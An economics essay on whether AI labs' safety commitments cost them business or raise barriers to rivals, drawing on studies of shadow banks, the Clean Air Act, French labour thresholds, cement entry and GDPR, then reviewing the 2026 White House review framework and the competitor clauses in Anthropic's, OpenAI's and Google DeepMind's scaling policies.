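It is hard to tell how much business an AI lab lost by making a safety promise, because prices and products were changing in the same months. The evidence is clearer in several older industries where a law burdened some firms for years but did not apply to others. Economists studying these industries have usually found that activity moved towards the firms or places the law did not cover. How far it moved depended largely on whether the exempt firms could grow.

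### Mortgages after the financial crisis

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. A *shadow bank* lends without taking deposits, so many banking rules don't apply to it. The shadow banks in the mortgage market are ordinary mortgage companies. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, regulators tightened the rules for banks. Shadow banks' share of conforming mortgages, the standard loans that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will buy, rose from under 20% in 2008 to almost 50% in 2015. This somewhat overstates their growth, because the largest shadow banks had left the market just before the 2008 figure.

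Online lenders were spreading at the same time, so either regulation or better technology might explain the growth. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues separated the two in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018) by comparing groups of lenders. Banks and shadow banks faced different rules. Among the shadow banks, *fintech* lenders such as Quicken Loans handled applications and approvals online, while the rest worked in the traditional way. All shadow banks escaped the same rules, so differences between the fintech lenders and the others probably came from technology.

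To find the effect of regulation, the researchers looked at four burdens that fell on some banks more than others. Some banks had to rebuild their capital. Some held a lot of mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect borrowers' payments for a fee), which new rules made less useful as capital. Others faced expensive lawsuits from the crisis, or got a new supervisor when the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision. If these burdens mattered, shadow banks should have gained most in the counties where the affected banks did most of the lending. In all four comparisons, banks shrank more in those counties, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

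The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an early version of the results, covering 3,117 counties, shadow banks gained 6.5 percentage points more in a county whose banks had average exposure to the lawsuits than in a county with no exposure. The estimate fell to about 2.3 points when the researchers adjusted for big banks' share of each county's lending. Big banks may have been retreating for reasons other than the lawsuits, but they also faced most of the lawsuits, so the adjustment could have removed some of the real effect.

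County comparisons only show differences between places, not how much of the national growth came from regulation. To estimate that, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which borrowers choose a lender by interest rate and service quality, and lenders enter the market when they expect to profit. They adjusted the model to match the real market, then reran the years after the crisis with neither the new burden on banks nor fintech, with the burden alone, and with fintech alone. Regulation accounted for roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for roughly 30%.

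The 60% depends on the model. The researchers chose the regulatory burden that made the model's banks lend as little as real banks did, rather than measuring it directly, so the 60% could include other causes of the banks' retreat. Sarto and Wang (2023) found that falling interest rates were one such cause. Banks' cheap deposits give them a large advantage over lenders that borrow in financial markets when rates are high, but the advantage shrinks when rates fall. A national fall in rates doesn't easily explain why shadow banks gained most where banks had the heaviest burdens, but it could account for part of the 60%.

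Shadow banks gained market share without charging much less than banks. Those that didn't lend online charged only 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points less, or at most $100 a year on a $200,000 loan. Fintech shadow banks, which did lend online, charged more than banks, apparently because borrowers would pay for convenience. Shadow banks grew most in the riskier lending that banks were leaving, and came to make about three quarters of the loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many borrowers with weaker credit.

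Lending to companies followed a similar pattern. Peydró and his co-authors (2021) used supervisors' records of large corporate loans shared by several lenders. They compared banks that held parts of the same loan at the same time, so differences between borrowers can't explain the results. Banks with less capital sold more of their holdings, especially of loans with higher capital requirements, and nonbanks took their place.

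Shadow banks gained little of the market for jumbo mortgages, even though they escaped the banks' capital rules there too. These loans are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, so a lender often has to keep them on its own books for years, and banks can fund them with deposits.

### Strict and lenient counties under the Clean Air Act

The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act regulated factories more strictly in counties that failed national air quality standards. A county that fails the standard for a pollutant is in *nonattainment* for that pollutant. In the 1970s and 1980s, a company making a large investment in such a county had to install state-of-the-art pollution-control equipment. From 1977, it also had to arrange a cut in emissions elsewhere in the county that was larger than the new plant's emissions. In counties that met the standard, large investments needed only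 cheaper equipment, and smaller ones were essentially unregulated.

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone 2001) combines these designations for all 3,070 counties with 1.75 million census records of manufacturing plants from 1967 to 1987. Comparing strict counties with lenient ones could mislead on its own, because other events also affected factories in strict counties. For example, the recession of the early 1980s hurt both clean and dirty factories around Pittsburgh, which was in nonattainment for several pollutants. The paper therefore also compares polluting plants with cleaner ones in the same county, and each plant's growth when its county passed with its growth when the county failed.

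He estimated that over 15 years the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the lenient ones, equal to 3.4% of all manufacturing employment. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 118,000 to 1.07 million jobs. The effect also varied by pollutant. In counties that failed the carbon monoxide standard, employment at plants emitting that gas was 16.3% lower after five years, while the sulphur dioxide rules had no measurable effect on jobs.

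Greenstone points out that the total probably exaggerates the loss. Suppose a company closes a plant with 100 jobs in a strict county and opens an identical one in a lenient county. The strict county has lost 100 jobs, but the gap between the counties has widened by 200, so the comparison counts the move twice. If every job had moved this way, the strict counties would have lost about 295,000 jobs and the country none. Greenstone also measured activity by place, and a firm with factories in both kinds of county could shift production without losing market share.

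Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (2000), come closer to showing which firms gained. Polluting industries opened 26% to 45% fewer new plants in nonattainment areas. Larger plants faced stricter rules and enforcement, so industries with large plants were affected most, and production shifted towards single-plant firms, which faced less regulation. An earlier version of the study, *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, found that new plants in these areas started out 50% to 100% larger than elsewhere, though the difference had vanished among plants more than ten years old. Companies may have built everything at once to avoid seeking a new permit for each expansion.

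### French firms that stop at 49 employees

A firm that is exempt from a rule because it is small can lose the exemption by growing. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), estimated the cost of these laws from data on all French firms between 1995 and 2007.

Garicano and colleagues compared the actual range of firm sizes with the range they would expect without the laws, because the laws covered the entire country and left no lenient region for comparison. In their model, better managers run bigger firms, so the number of firms should decline smoothly as size increases. But far more French firms have 49 employees than 50. A manager who would otherwise employ 52 people can earn more by stopping at 49, while one who would employ 200 accepts the cost and keeps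 hiring. The number of firms missing just above 49 employees, and the size at which the gap ends, indicate how expensive the laws are. The researchers put the cost at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

In an earlier version, small firms were the main winners, while workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms lost out. But a firm that won't hire a fiftieth employee is unlikely to take much of the market from a large competitor. A burden of this size also wouldn't shift much market share. In the three-firm model used earlier for airlines, raising both incumbents' unit costs by 2.3% increases the entrant's share only from 33.3% to 34.7%.

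California's $500 million revenue threshold is much less likely to stop an AI developer from growing. Anthropic took in that much in less than three days in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up that stayed at $499 million to avoid publishing a framework and some reports would give up a lot of potential revenue. Voluntary promises have no threshold, so a developer that hasn't made them can grow as large as its customers and governments allow.

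### When the old plants are exempt

Lawmakers often exempt existing firms and put the burden on new ones. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reviewed rules that set stricter standards for newer equipment. New Source Review, another part of the Clean Air Act, is a well-studied example. It requires a new power plant to match the best available emissions controls, but exempts an existing plant unless the owner makes a substantial modification that increases emissions.

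Stavins explains the effect with a model of when to replace a machine. The owner scraps it when a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine earns in a year, and competition keeps earnings at the level where buying a new one just breaks even. Suppose, with invented numbers and no interest, that a new machine costs $50,000 and its annual maintenance cost starts at zero and rises steadily by $1,000 a year. The owner breaks even when the machine earns $10,000 a year and lasts ten years, because the $100,000 it earns covers $50,000 of maintenance and the $50,000 purchase price.

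Suppose a rule for new machines raises their price to $72,000. Firms buy fewer of them and customers pay more, until a machine brings in $12,000 a year and is run for twelve years. Firms that already own a machine earn an extra $2,000 a year and can profitably run it for two more years, without spending anything on pollution control.

Studies of power plants fit this prediction. Stavins cites research by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, which found that environmental regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. Some utilities also used their new coal plants less than their old ones, because the sulphur filters required on the new plants were so expensive to run.

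*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found that even thirty years after the rule began, the exemption raised a coal boiler's chance of surviving another year by 1.5 percentage points and its running time by about 800 hours a year. If a boiler would otherwise have a 3% chance of closing each year, the exemption halves that risk, and after twenty years 74% of exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 54% without the exemption.

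Existing firms have an obvious reason to support such rules, and companies that might build a competing plant are poorly placed to object. Stavins considers this one of the main reasons the rules are so common. The protection is limited, because an established firm that wants to expand must also meet the new standard. Old plants aren't always fully exempt, either. In Greenstone's data, plants that stayed open throughout a five-year period also grew more slowly in the strict counties, where states had to limit existing plants' emissions too.

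An exemption for old products would do little for an AI lab. Stavins expects such exemptions to matter most for long-lived equipment. A coal plant can run for half a century, while a lab may replace its best model within months. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave models already on sale in August 2025 two more years to comply. By late 2026, a lab relying on that extension would have been selling a badly outdated model.

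### How well do these cases fit AI?

Mortgage lending is the closest match to the worry about AI labs, because established firms there lost customers to a different kind of competitor. This suggests that the competitor's ability to expand matters as much as the burden on established firms.

Shadow banks could also count on the banks' burden lasting. A bank losing business to a rival still can't hold less capital than the law requires, so a mortgage company could hire staff and open offices knowing that its advantage would still exist in a few years. An AI company hoping to profit from a competitor's safety promise has no such assurance. A rival that signed a three-year server lease to attract customers who disliked Anthropic's data-retention rule for Fable 5 would have lost its main selling point within six months.

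The entrant's freedom from safety commitments may not last either. Greenstone doubted that all the lost production had moved to lenient counties, partly because counties often changed status, so a company couldn't be sure of escaping the rules by moving. xAI and DeepSeek both took on safety obligations after they began competing with the incumbents, so an investor in an uncommitted developer should probably expect it to do the same.

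Conforming mortgages are nearly interchangeable because they must all meet the same standards before Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac will buy them. AI models are close substitutes for some work but poor ones for other work. Customers on OpenRouter pay much more per token for closed models, which suggests they don't think the cheaper ones are as good for every job. This quality gap helps a lab keep customers when it adds a safeguard to its best model. It helps less when the lab withholds that model, because customers then compare rivals' products with the lab's older ones.

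Money is a bigger obstacle to entry in AI than it was in mortgages. A shadow bank could sell a loan soon after making it and lend the proceeds again, so it needed little capital of its own. A frontier AI developer needs a huge supply of chips to train a model before it has anything to sell. American export controls make those chips harder for Chinese developers to get, and xAI, which has the chips, now has safety commitments too.

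Open weights solve part of this problem. Once a developer publishes a model, hosting companies can supply the computers to run it, much as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supplied the money for shadow banks' loans. But a shadow bank got paid when it sold a loan, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing when someone else hosts it and still has to pay to train the next one. Escaping the rules may therefore not be enough to win the market for the most expensive models, just as it wasn't enough for shadow banks to win the market for jumbo mortgages.

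Under the Clean Air Act, a manufacturer could build its next factory in a county with looser rules. An AI lab has fewer ways to move its activity, because its promises usually apply to its models wherever it runs them. Some incumbents can still profit when a customer switches to another developer's open-weight model, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to such models through their cloud services.

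Whether customers move to rivals also depends on the type of burden. A shortage of capital limited how much a bank could lend, and borrowers it turned away had to go elsewhere even if they preferred the bank. Anthropic's redesigned safety filter has no comparable effect on most customers. Refusing a contract or withholding a finished model is much more like the capital shortage, especially if a rival has something similar ready to sell.

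## Can safety commitments keep entrants out instead?

The Clean Air Act's stricter rules for new power plants protected the owners of old ones. Safety commitments could similarly protect AI incumbents if they lead to requirements that a large lab can easily meet and a newcomer can't. Entrants would then lose business because of the incumbents' promises, the reverse of what happened to the airlines.

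### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can try to drive out a competitor by selling below cost until the competitor gives up, which economists call predatory pricing. This is expensive because a large firm loses money on far more sales than its small competitor does, and it may never earn the money back. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper strategy, in which the firm makes it more expensive for its competitors to do business.

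A firm that raises a competitor's costs can profit even if the competitor survives, because the competitor sells less and the firm can immediately raise its price or sell more. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed a mining case in which an industry-wide wage agreement cost small firms, which relied on labour, more than large ones, which relied on machinery. Regulation can have the same effect. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

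An incumbent can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the market price rises by more. In the three-firm model from the airline comparison, each unit costs 40 to make and each firm earns a profit of 225. If a testing rule adds 2 to each incumbent's unit cost and 8 to the entrant's, the price rises by 3, from 55 to 58. Each incumbent then sells 16 units and makes 16 on each, so its profit rises to 256, while the entrant's falls to 100. In this model, the incumbents gain whenever the rule costs the entrant more than twice as much per unit as it costs them.

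A voluntary safety commitment doesn't keep entrants out by itself, because it raises costs only for the company that makes it. To hurt rivals, incumbents need something that raises their rivals' costs too, such as a law or customers who won't buy from a developer without the same safeguards.

### A fixed cost that incumbents have already paid

Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early theory dealt mainly with costs that grow with output. Fixed costs, such as most of those in the White House Accord, don't change the shares of firms already competing, but they can stop a new firm from entering.

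A fixed cost is hardest on a small firm, which has fewer sales to spread it over. If an evaluation team and an audit cost $10 million a year, a start-up with yearly revenue of $50 million would spend a fifth of it on them. Anthropic took in $10 million in less than an hour and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

In the three-firm model, each firm earns 225 when all three compete. With only two firms, the price is 60 instead of 55 and each earns 400. These profits can be treated as totals over several years. If the government requires a one-off certification that costs 230 and both incumbents already have it, the entrant would have to pay 230 to earn 225. It therefore stays out, and each incumbent's operating profit is 400 instead of 225.

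The incumbents would not want this rule if they had to pay for the certification again. Each would keep only 170 of its 400, less than it earned with a third competitor and no rule. No fee that all three firms had to pay would help the incumbents in this example, because keeping the entrant out would take a fee of at least 225, and the incumbents would gain only if the fee were below 175.

Incumbents can gain from a fee that everyone pays if the entrant has higher costs. Suppose the entrant's unit cost is 48 because it has less experience. Without a fee, it earns 81 and each incumbent earns 289. A fee of 100 would exceed the entrant's profit, so it stays out, and each incumbent earns 300 after paying the fee.

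An established AI lab has already hired evaluators, built filters and written a safety framework. But it still has to test and report on every new model, so it has done only part of the work a newcomer would face.

### Cement plants that nobody built

The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required large polluters, including cement plants, to get operating permits. Anyone building a new cement plant also had to go through an extra environmental review, which industry sources expected to cost $5–10 million. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, counted 15 entries into regional cement markets in the decade before the amendments and four in the years after them.

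Companies might have stopped building plants for other reasons, so Ryan estimated the cost of entry. In his model, a company compares the cost of a plant with the profits it expects, given how much its regional competitors can produce. If companies stay out of markets that look profitable, entry must be expensive. He estimated that the average cost of entry rose by 22% after 1990, while other costs hardly changed.

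Ryan then simulated a typical regional market with two incumbents and two possible entrants, first with the old entry cost and then with the new one. With the higher cost, all four firms competed for about 40% less time, and the average price was about 2% higher. The larger incumbent's profits rose by $33 million, or 6%, far more than the $5–10 million the industry expected an operating permit to cost. Customers lost about $63 million, before counting any benefit from cleaner air.

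In a simulated market that began with no firms, producers earned less after the change because they all had to pay the higher entry cost. The incumbents in the first simulation gained because they had built their plants before the change.

The size of the effect is doubtful. The estimate is imprecise, and a 22% increase is about $41 million, several times what the industry expected the new review to cost. Ryan also had no unregulated cement plants for comparison, so the increase may partly reflect other things that discouraged building after 1990.

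### Privacy law and small suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricted what companies could do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. Around a third of all apps left the store in the surrounding months. Together, those apps had accounted for only about 3.3% of total usage.

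The fall in new apps was probably more important. Entry dropped by 47%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations dropped by 40%. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so the missing ones would have included many that people wanted. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had removed many of the old apps itself. In December 2017 the company announced a minimum technical standard for apps, and in 2018 it began its first big clear-out of outdated ones. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store shrank much less. Janßen and colleagues found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely as others to disappear within a quarter. That could be the effect of a privacy law, but it could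 also be because Google was removing apps without privacy policies that year, as the Oxford researchers suggested.

The number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, so Google is less likely to have caused the fall in entry. But GDPR may not have caused all of it either. The law affected developers worldwide, so Janßen and colleagues could find no comparable group of unaffected developers.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured more directly whether large companies gained, which app counts don't show. They studied the outside suppliers that websites use to place advertisements, host videos and count visitors. They scanned more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a browser that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site's homepage contacted. Within a week of the law taking effect, the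 average site had cut its suppliers by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and nearly zero for a market of many tiny firms. This index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped only one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration fell among suppliers other than Google and Facebook.

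Websites may have kept Google because its product was better, or because a large supplier seemed less likely to get them into legal trouble. If fear of legal trouble was the reason, Google would have gained even if compliance cost every supplier the same. A bank could likewise choose OpenAI over a cheaper start-up because that choice is easier to defend to its regulator.

By the end of 2018 the number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so website owners may have stopped worrying about fines. The number of suppliers per site had also been growing before the law, which makes the later figures hard to interpret. A weakly enforced AI rule might also protect incumbents only briefly.

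### The federal review that few companies had read

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary process for reviewing powerful AI models before release. They finished it by 1 August and presented it at the White House three days later to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it. The administration chose not to publish the framework, and much of what is publicly known about it comes from unnamed sources in news reports such as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

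A developer can submit a nearly finished model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but Nolan's source said it didn't clearly define either term. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used to make that decision may be classified.

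A full 30-day review could use up about a third of the leading closed lab's three-month lead over the best open-weight model. A lab could do its own final checks at the same time, but Nolan reports that the framework may limit employees' access to the model during the review.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, and Nolan reports two opposite views of how this affects competition. Some people think it helps developers trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models with government approval, which open-weight developers may be unable to get. Even companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model.

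Whether safety commitments keep entrants out probably depends on the customer. A software start-up looking for a cheap coding model has little reason to care about a federal review, while a defence contractor might insist on one. Most private buyers would find it hard to rely on approval under an unpublished framework, because they couldn't tell what tests a model had to pass. Federal agencies would have less trouble, since their own government did the testing.

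Critics also objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares it with banking, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. Similarly, a small lab can't prepare for tests it hasn't seen.

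Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised with the Center for Democracy and Technology, they warned that sharing the document only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

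Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued earlier that month to obtain the framework.

Large labs do seem to have had an advantage here, because a company that knows the rules can plan a model's training and launch around them. But the letter came from advocacy groups, not AI developers, and the groups named no lab that had lost a customer or postponed a product. The framework was also voluntary and only about a month old. Its critics had identified a way capture could happen but hadn't shown that it had affected anyone's sales.

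### Would compliance costs stop a serious competitor?

California's safety law exempts developers with low revenue from most of its duties. These developers include most of the incumbents' rivals, so the law doesn't look like an attempt to crush small competitors by raising their costs. The EU's AI Act has no such exemption for the most powerful models, so the worry that it keeps entrants out is more reasonable.

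Compliance can also cost little compared with training. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would then cost about $140 million. The hypothetical $10 million safety programme would add about 7% to that, and a smaller percentage if training costs included salaries and failed experiments.

A training run at the EU's threshold, which is a tenth as high, would cost about $14 million, and the same programme would add around 70% to that. A smaller developer could probably manage with a cheaper programme. But as chips improve, companies with less and less money will be able to train models that cross these thresholds, so a fixed cost that hardly matters to the first developers covered by a law could matter a great deal to later ones.

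A newcomer also needs people who can test dangerous models, and such people are scarce. The Accord's six signatories are due to hire outside auditors at the same time, which might raise the price of audits for everyone else. Salop and Scheffman list competition for scarce inputs as a way to raise rivals' costs, and it could happen here without anyone intending it. Over time, this demand should attract more people into auditing. Newcomers can also copy methods that the incumbents paid to develop, or buy an evaluation, as DeepSeek did from Concordia AI.

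Market figures so far show little sign of a barrier. Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter more than doubled during roughly the first year of California's law, and xAI won more American business customers while taking on more safety obligations. But these figures cover only products that reached the market, so they leave out any AI company that never started because of compliance costs, the equivalent of the cement plants that nobody built.

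### How a promise becomes a requirement

A promise binds rivals most surely when legislators copy it into law, as California and the EU did with the labs' safety frameworks. If they copied the Accord next, the required external auditor and board committee would cost its signatories little extra, because they have already promised to have both.

How legislators do this would affect who benefits. Nolan describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a civilian-led federal system to oversee frontier AI. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its work. Published rules would remove the advantage of having attended a private briefing, though small developers would still have to pay to comply.

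Large buyers can make safety commitments a requirement without any new law. If federal agencies bought only models that had been through the August review, open-weight developers could lose those contracts however low their prices were. Companies could similarly demand an audit report from every AI supplier. But government purchasing doesn't always favour safety commitments, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

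Insurers might also reward safety commitments. An insurer that covers a hospital against AI mistakes could charge less if an outsider had audited the model, or refuse to cover a model that nobody monitors. The hospital would then have a financial reason to avoid developers without those safeguards, even if it had never considered their safety policies.

Voluntary practices can also affect lawsuits, because courts often consider what is normal in an industry when they decide whether a company was careless. If every large lab filters requests about biological weapons, a developer without a filter may find it harder to defend itself in court after an attack.

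A standard that required developers to monitor how people use their models would burden open-weight developers far more than an audit fee would, because they can't monitor use once someone else is running the model. Closed labs already monitor use and can do it at little cost. The requirement would closely resemble the product standard that Salop and Scheffman described.

A government might have good safety reasons for adopting such a standard, but the standard would still help the closed labs. It would also be hard to enforce against everyone. Banks, hospitals and hosting companies would probably stop using models that didn't comply, but people who had the weights on their own computers could keep using them.

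## Do labs keep safety promises that cost them business?

Labs mostly keep their safety promises as long as they can afford the lost business. Anthropic's pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell behind was potentially one of the most expensive any lab had made. The company withdrew it in February 2026, before any competitor had forced it to choose between the pledge and its customers. It needed only its own board's approval to do so.

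### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge

Anthropic called its September 2023 policy a public commitment to a framework that would "evolve over time". The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more dangerous models. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting British government proposals, perhaps the most notable promise was to pause training, delay release, or both if the company's ability to build bigger models outran its ability to meet the matching safety level.

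The pledge was never absolute. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the later changes by pointing out that the company could always revise the policy. He added that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong had complained earlier, in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic had presented it in a way that misled people worried about AI safety.

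Anthropic's first revisions were small, but several moved the rules towards what the company was already doing. The 2023 policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous threshold. After a year, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests weren't designed to establish that margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict the margin with its methods. The new version replaced the fixed margin with a general requirement to estimate how models would improve.

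In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that stopping a few insiders would hardly reduce it. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to start meeting it.

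Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the company's central public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to the next threshold, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February it said its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do this, but that confidently ruling it out was getting harder. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone.

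The company's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build better safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped gradually loses its ability to do useful safety research or influence policy. Keeping the promise could therefore make the world less safe.

Anthropic gave three further reasons when it announced the change:

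- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly on safety and were giving priority to competitiveness, so Anthropic couldn't count on them to impose the same limits on everyone.
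- Some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic had managed the ASL-3 safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs". It changed the policy because it expected the later levels to be much harder, and said openly that it wanted to do so before reaching them. Companies are usually less candid about why they are withdrawing a promise. Because the change came first, we don't know whether Anthropic would have kept its original commitments at those levels.

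Anthropic replaced the pledge with two softer obligations. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Such goals can still lead to safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chooses goals it thinks it can achieve, so it is unlikely to lose much market share by pursuing them.

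### When Anthropic would still have to wait

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.4 defines as models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research plausibly doubles the overall rate of AI progress. Anthropic still listed this version, from July, as current on 2 December.

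| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do | Yes, until it matches them |
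| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two commitments can delay a model, but only when Anthropic is unlikely to lose customers to a careless competitor as a result. The first applies when Anthropic is well ahead, and the second applies when its competitors are being careful too. The table doesn't include the situation most dangerous to Anthropic's market share, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

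Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, OpenAI is three months behind, and Anthropic needs five months to make its safety argument. Anthropic would have to wait at first, but its lead would shrink each week, and after about two months it might no longer consider the lead significant. Its duty to delay would then end, unless OpenAI and any other competitor close to such a model had strong safety arguments of their own. In that case, Anthropic would have to match them.

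This could soon matter, since Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach the threshold. The July revision makes the threshold somewhat harder to reach. Anthropic doesn't count the rate of progress as doubled if AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down, leaving overall progress level.

If Anthropic justifies a risky decision partly by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, however, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to alert the public and governments. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps govern the company must both approve the Risk Report. These requirements impose fixed compliance costs, though meeting them might embarrass a company enough to make it hesitate.

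Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced on 30 November, shows that the company will sometimes wait without being obliged to. Dario Amodei presented it as the company's own decision, and no similar pause is known from the years when the policy contained the pledge. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the whole industry to adopt a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

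Investors didn't seem to mind. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning. This is weak evidence about the cost of waiting, because some buyers may have been responding to rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its own policy in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, each with its own safeguards. Under the section on "marginal risk", the company may reduce those safeguards because of a competitor, but only on four conditions:

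1. It has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.
2. It judges that reducing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is weak because OpenAI could do very little and still be more protective than a competitor that has published a model's weights with hardly any protection. The second condition constrains OpenAI more, but OpenAI judges whether it has been met.

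OpenAI and Anthropic place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until it has evidence that a competitor is being careless. Anthropic has a duty to delay a highly capable model only when it has evidence that competitors are far behind or being careful. Good evidence about another company's safeguards is hard to get, so in many cases neither company will have it and only OpenAI will still be bound.

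Google DeepMind is vaguer than either. When it revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it said that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and described these as recommendations for the industry collectively. It also warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar, but it didn't specify how many others or how similar.

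### Has any lab used such a clause?

As of early December 2026, no lab is publicly known to have reduced its safeguards because a competitor lacked them. In its July policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones overtake them, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause requires it to announce any such reduction, and it is not known to have announced one. Google DeepMind's wording is so loose that outsiders might not be able to tell if it had made one.

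OpenAI could at least have tried to argue that its first condition was met. xAI released a frontier model without a safety report in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 anyone could download a Chinese model with hacking abilities only six or seven months behind those of the best closed models.

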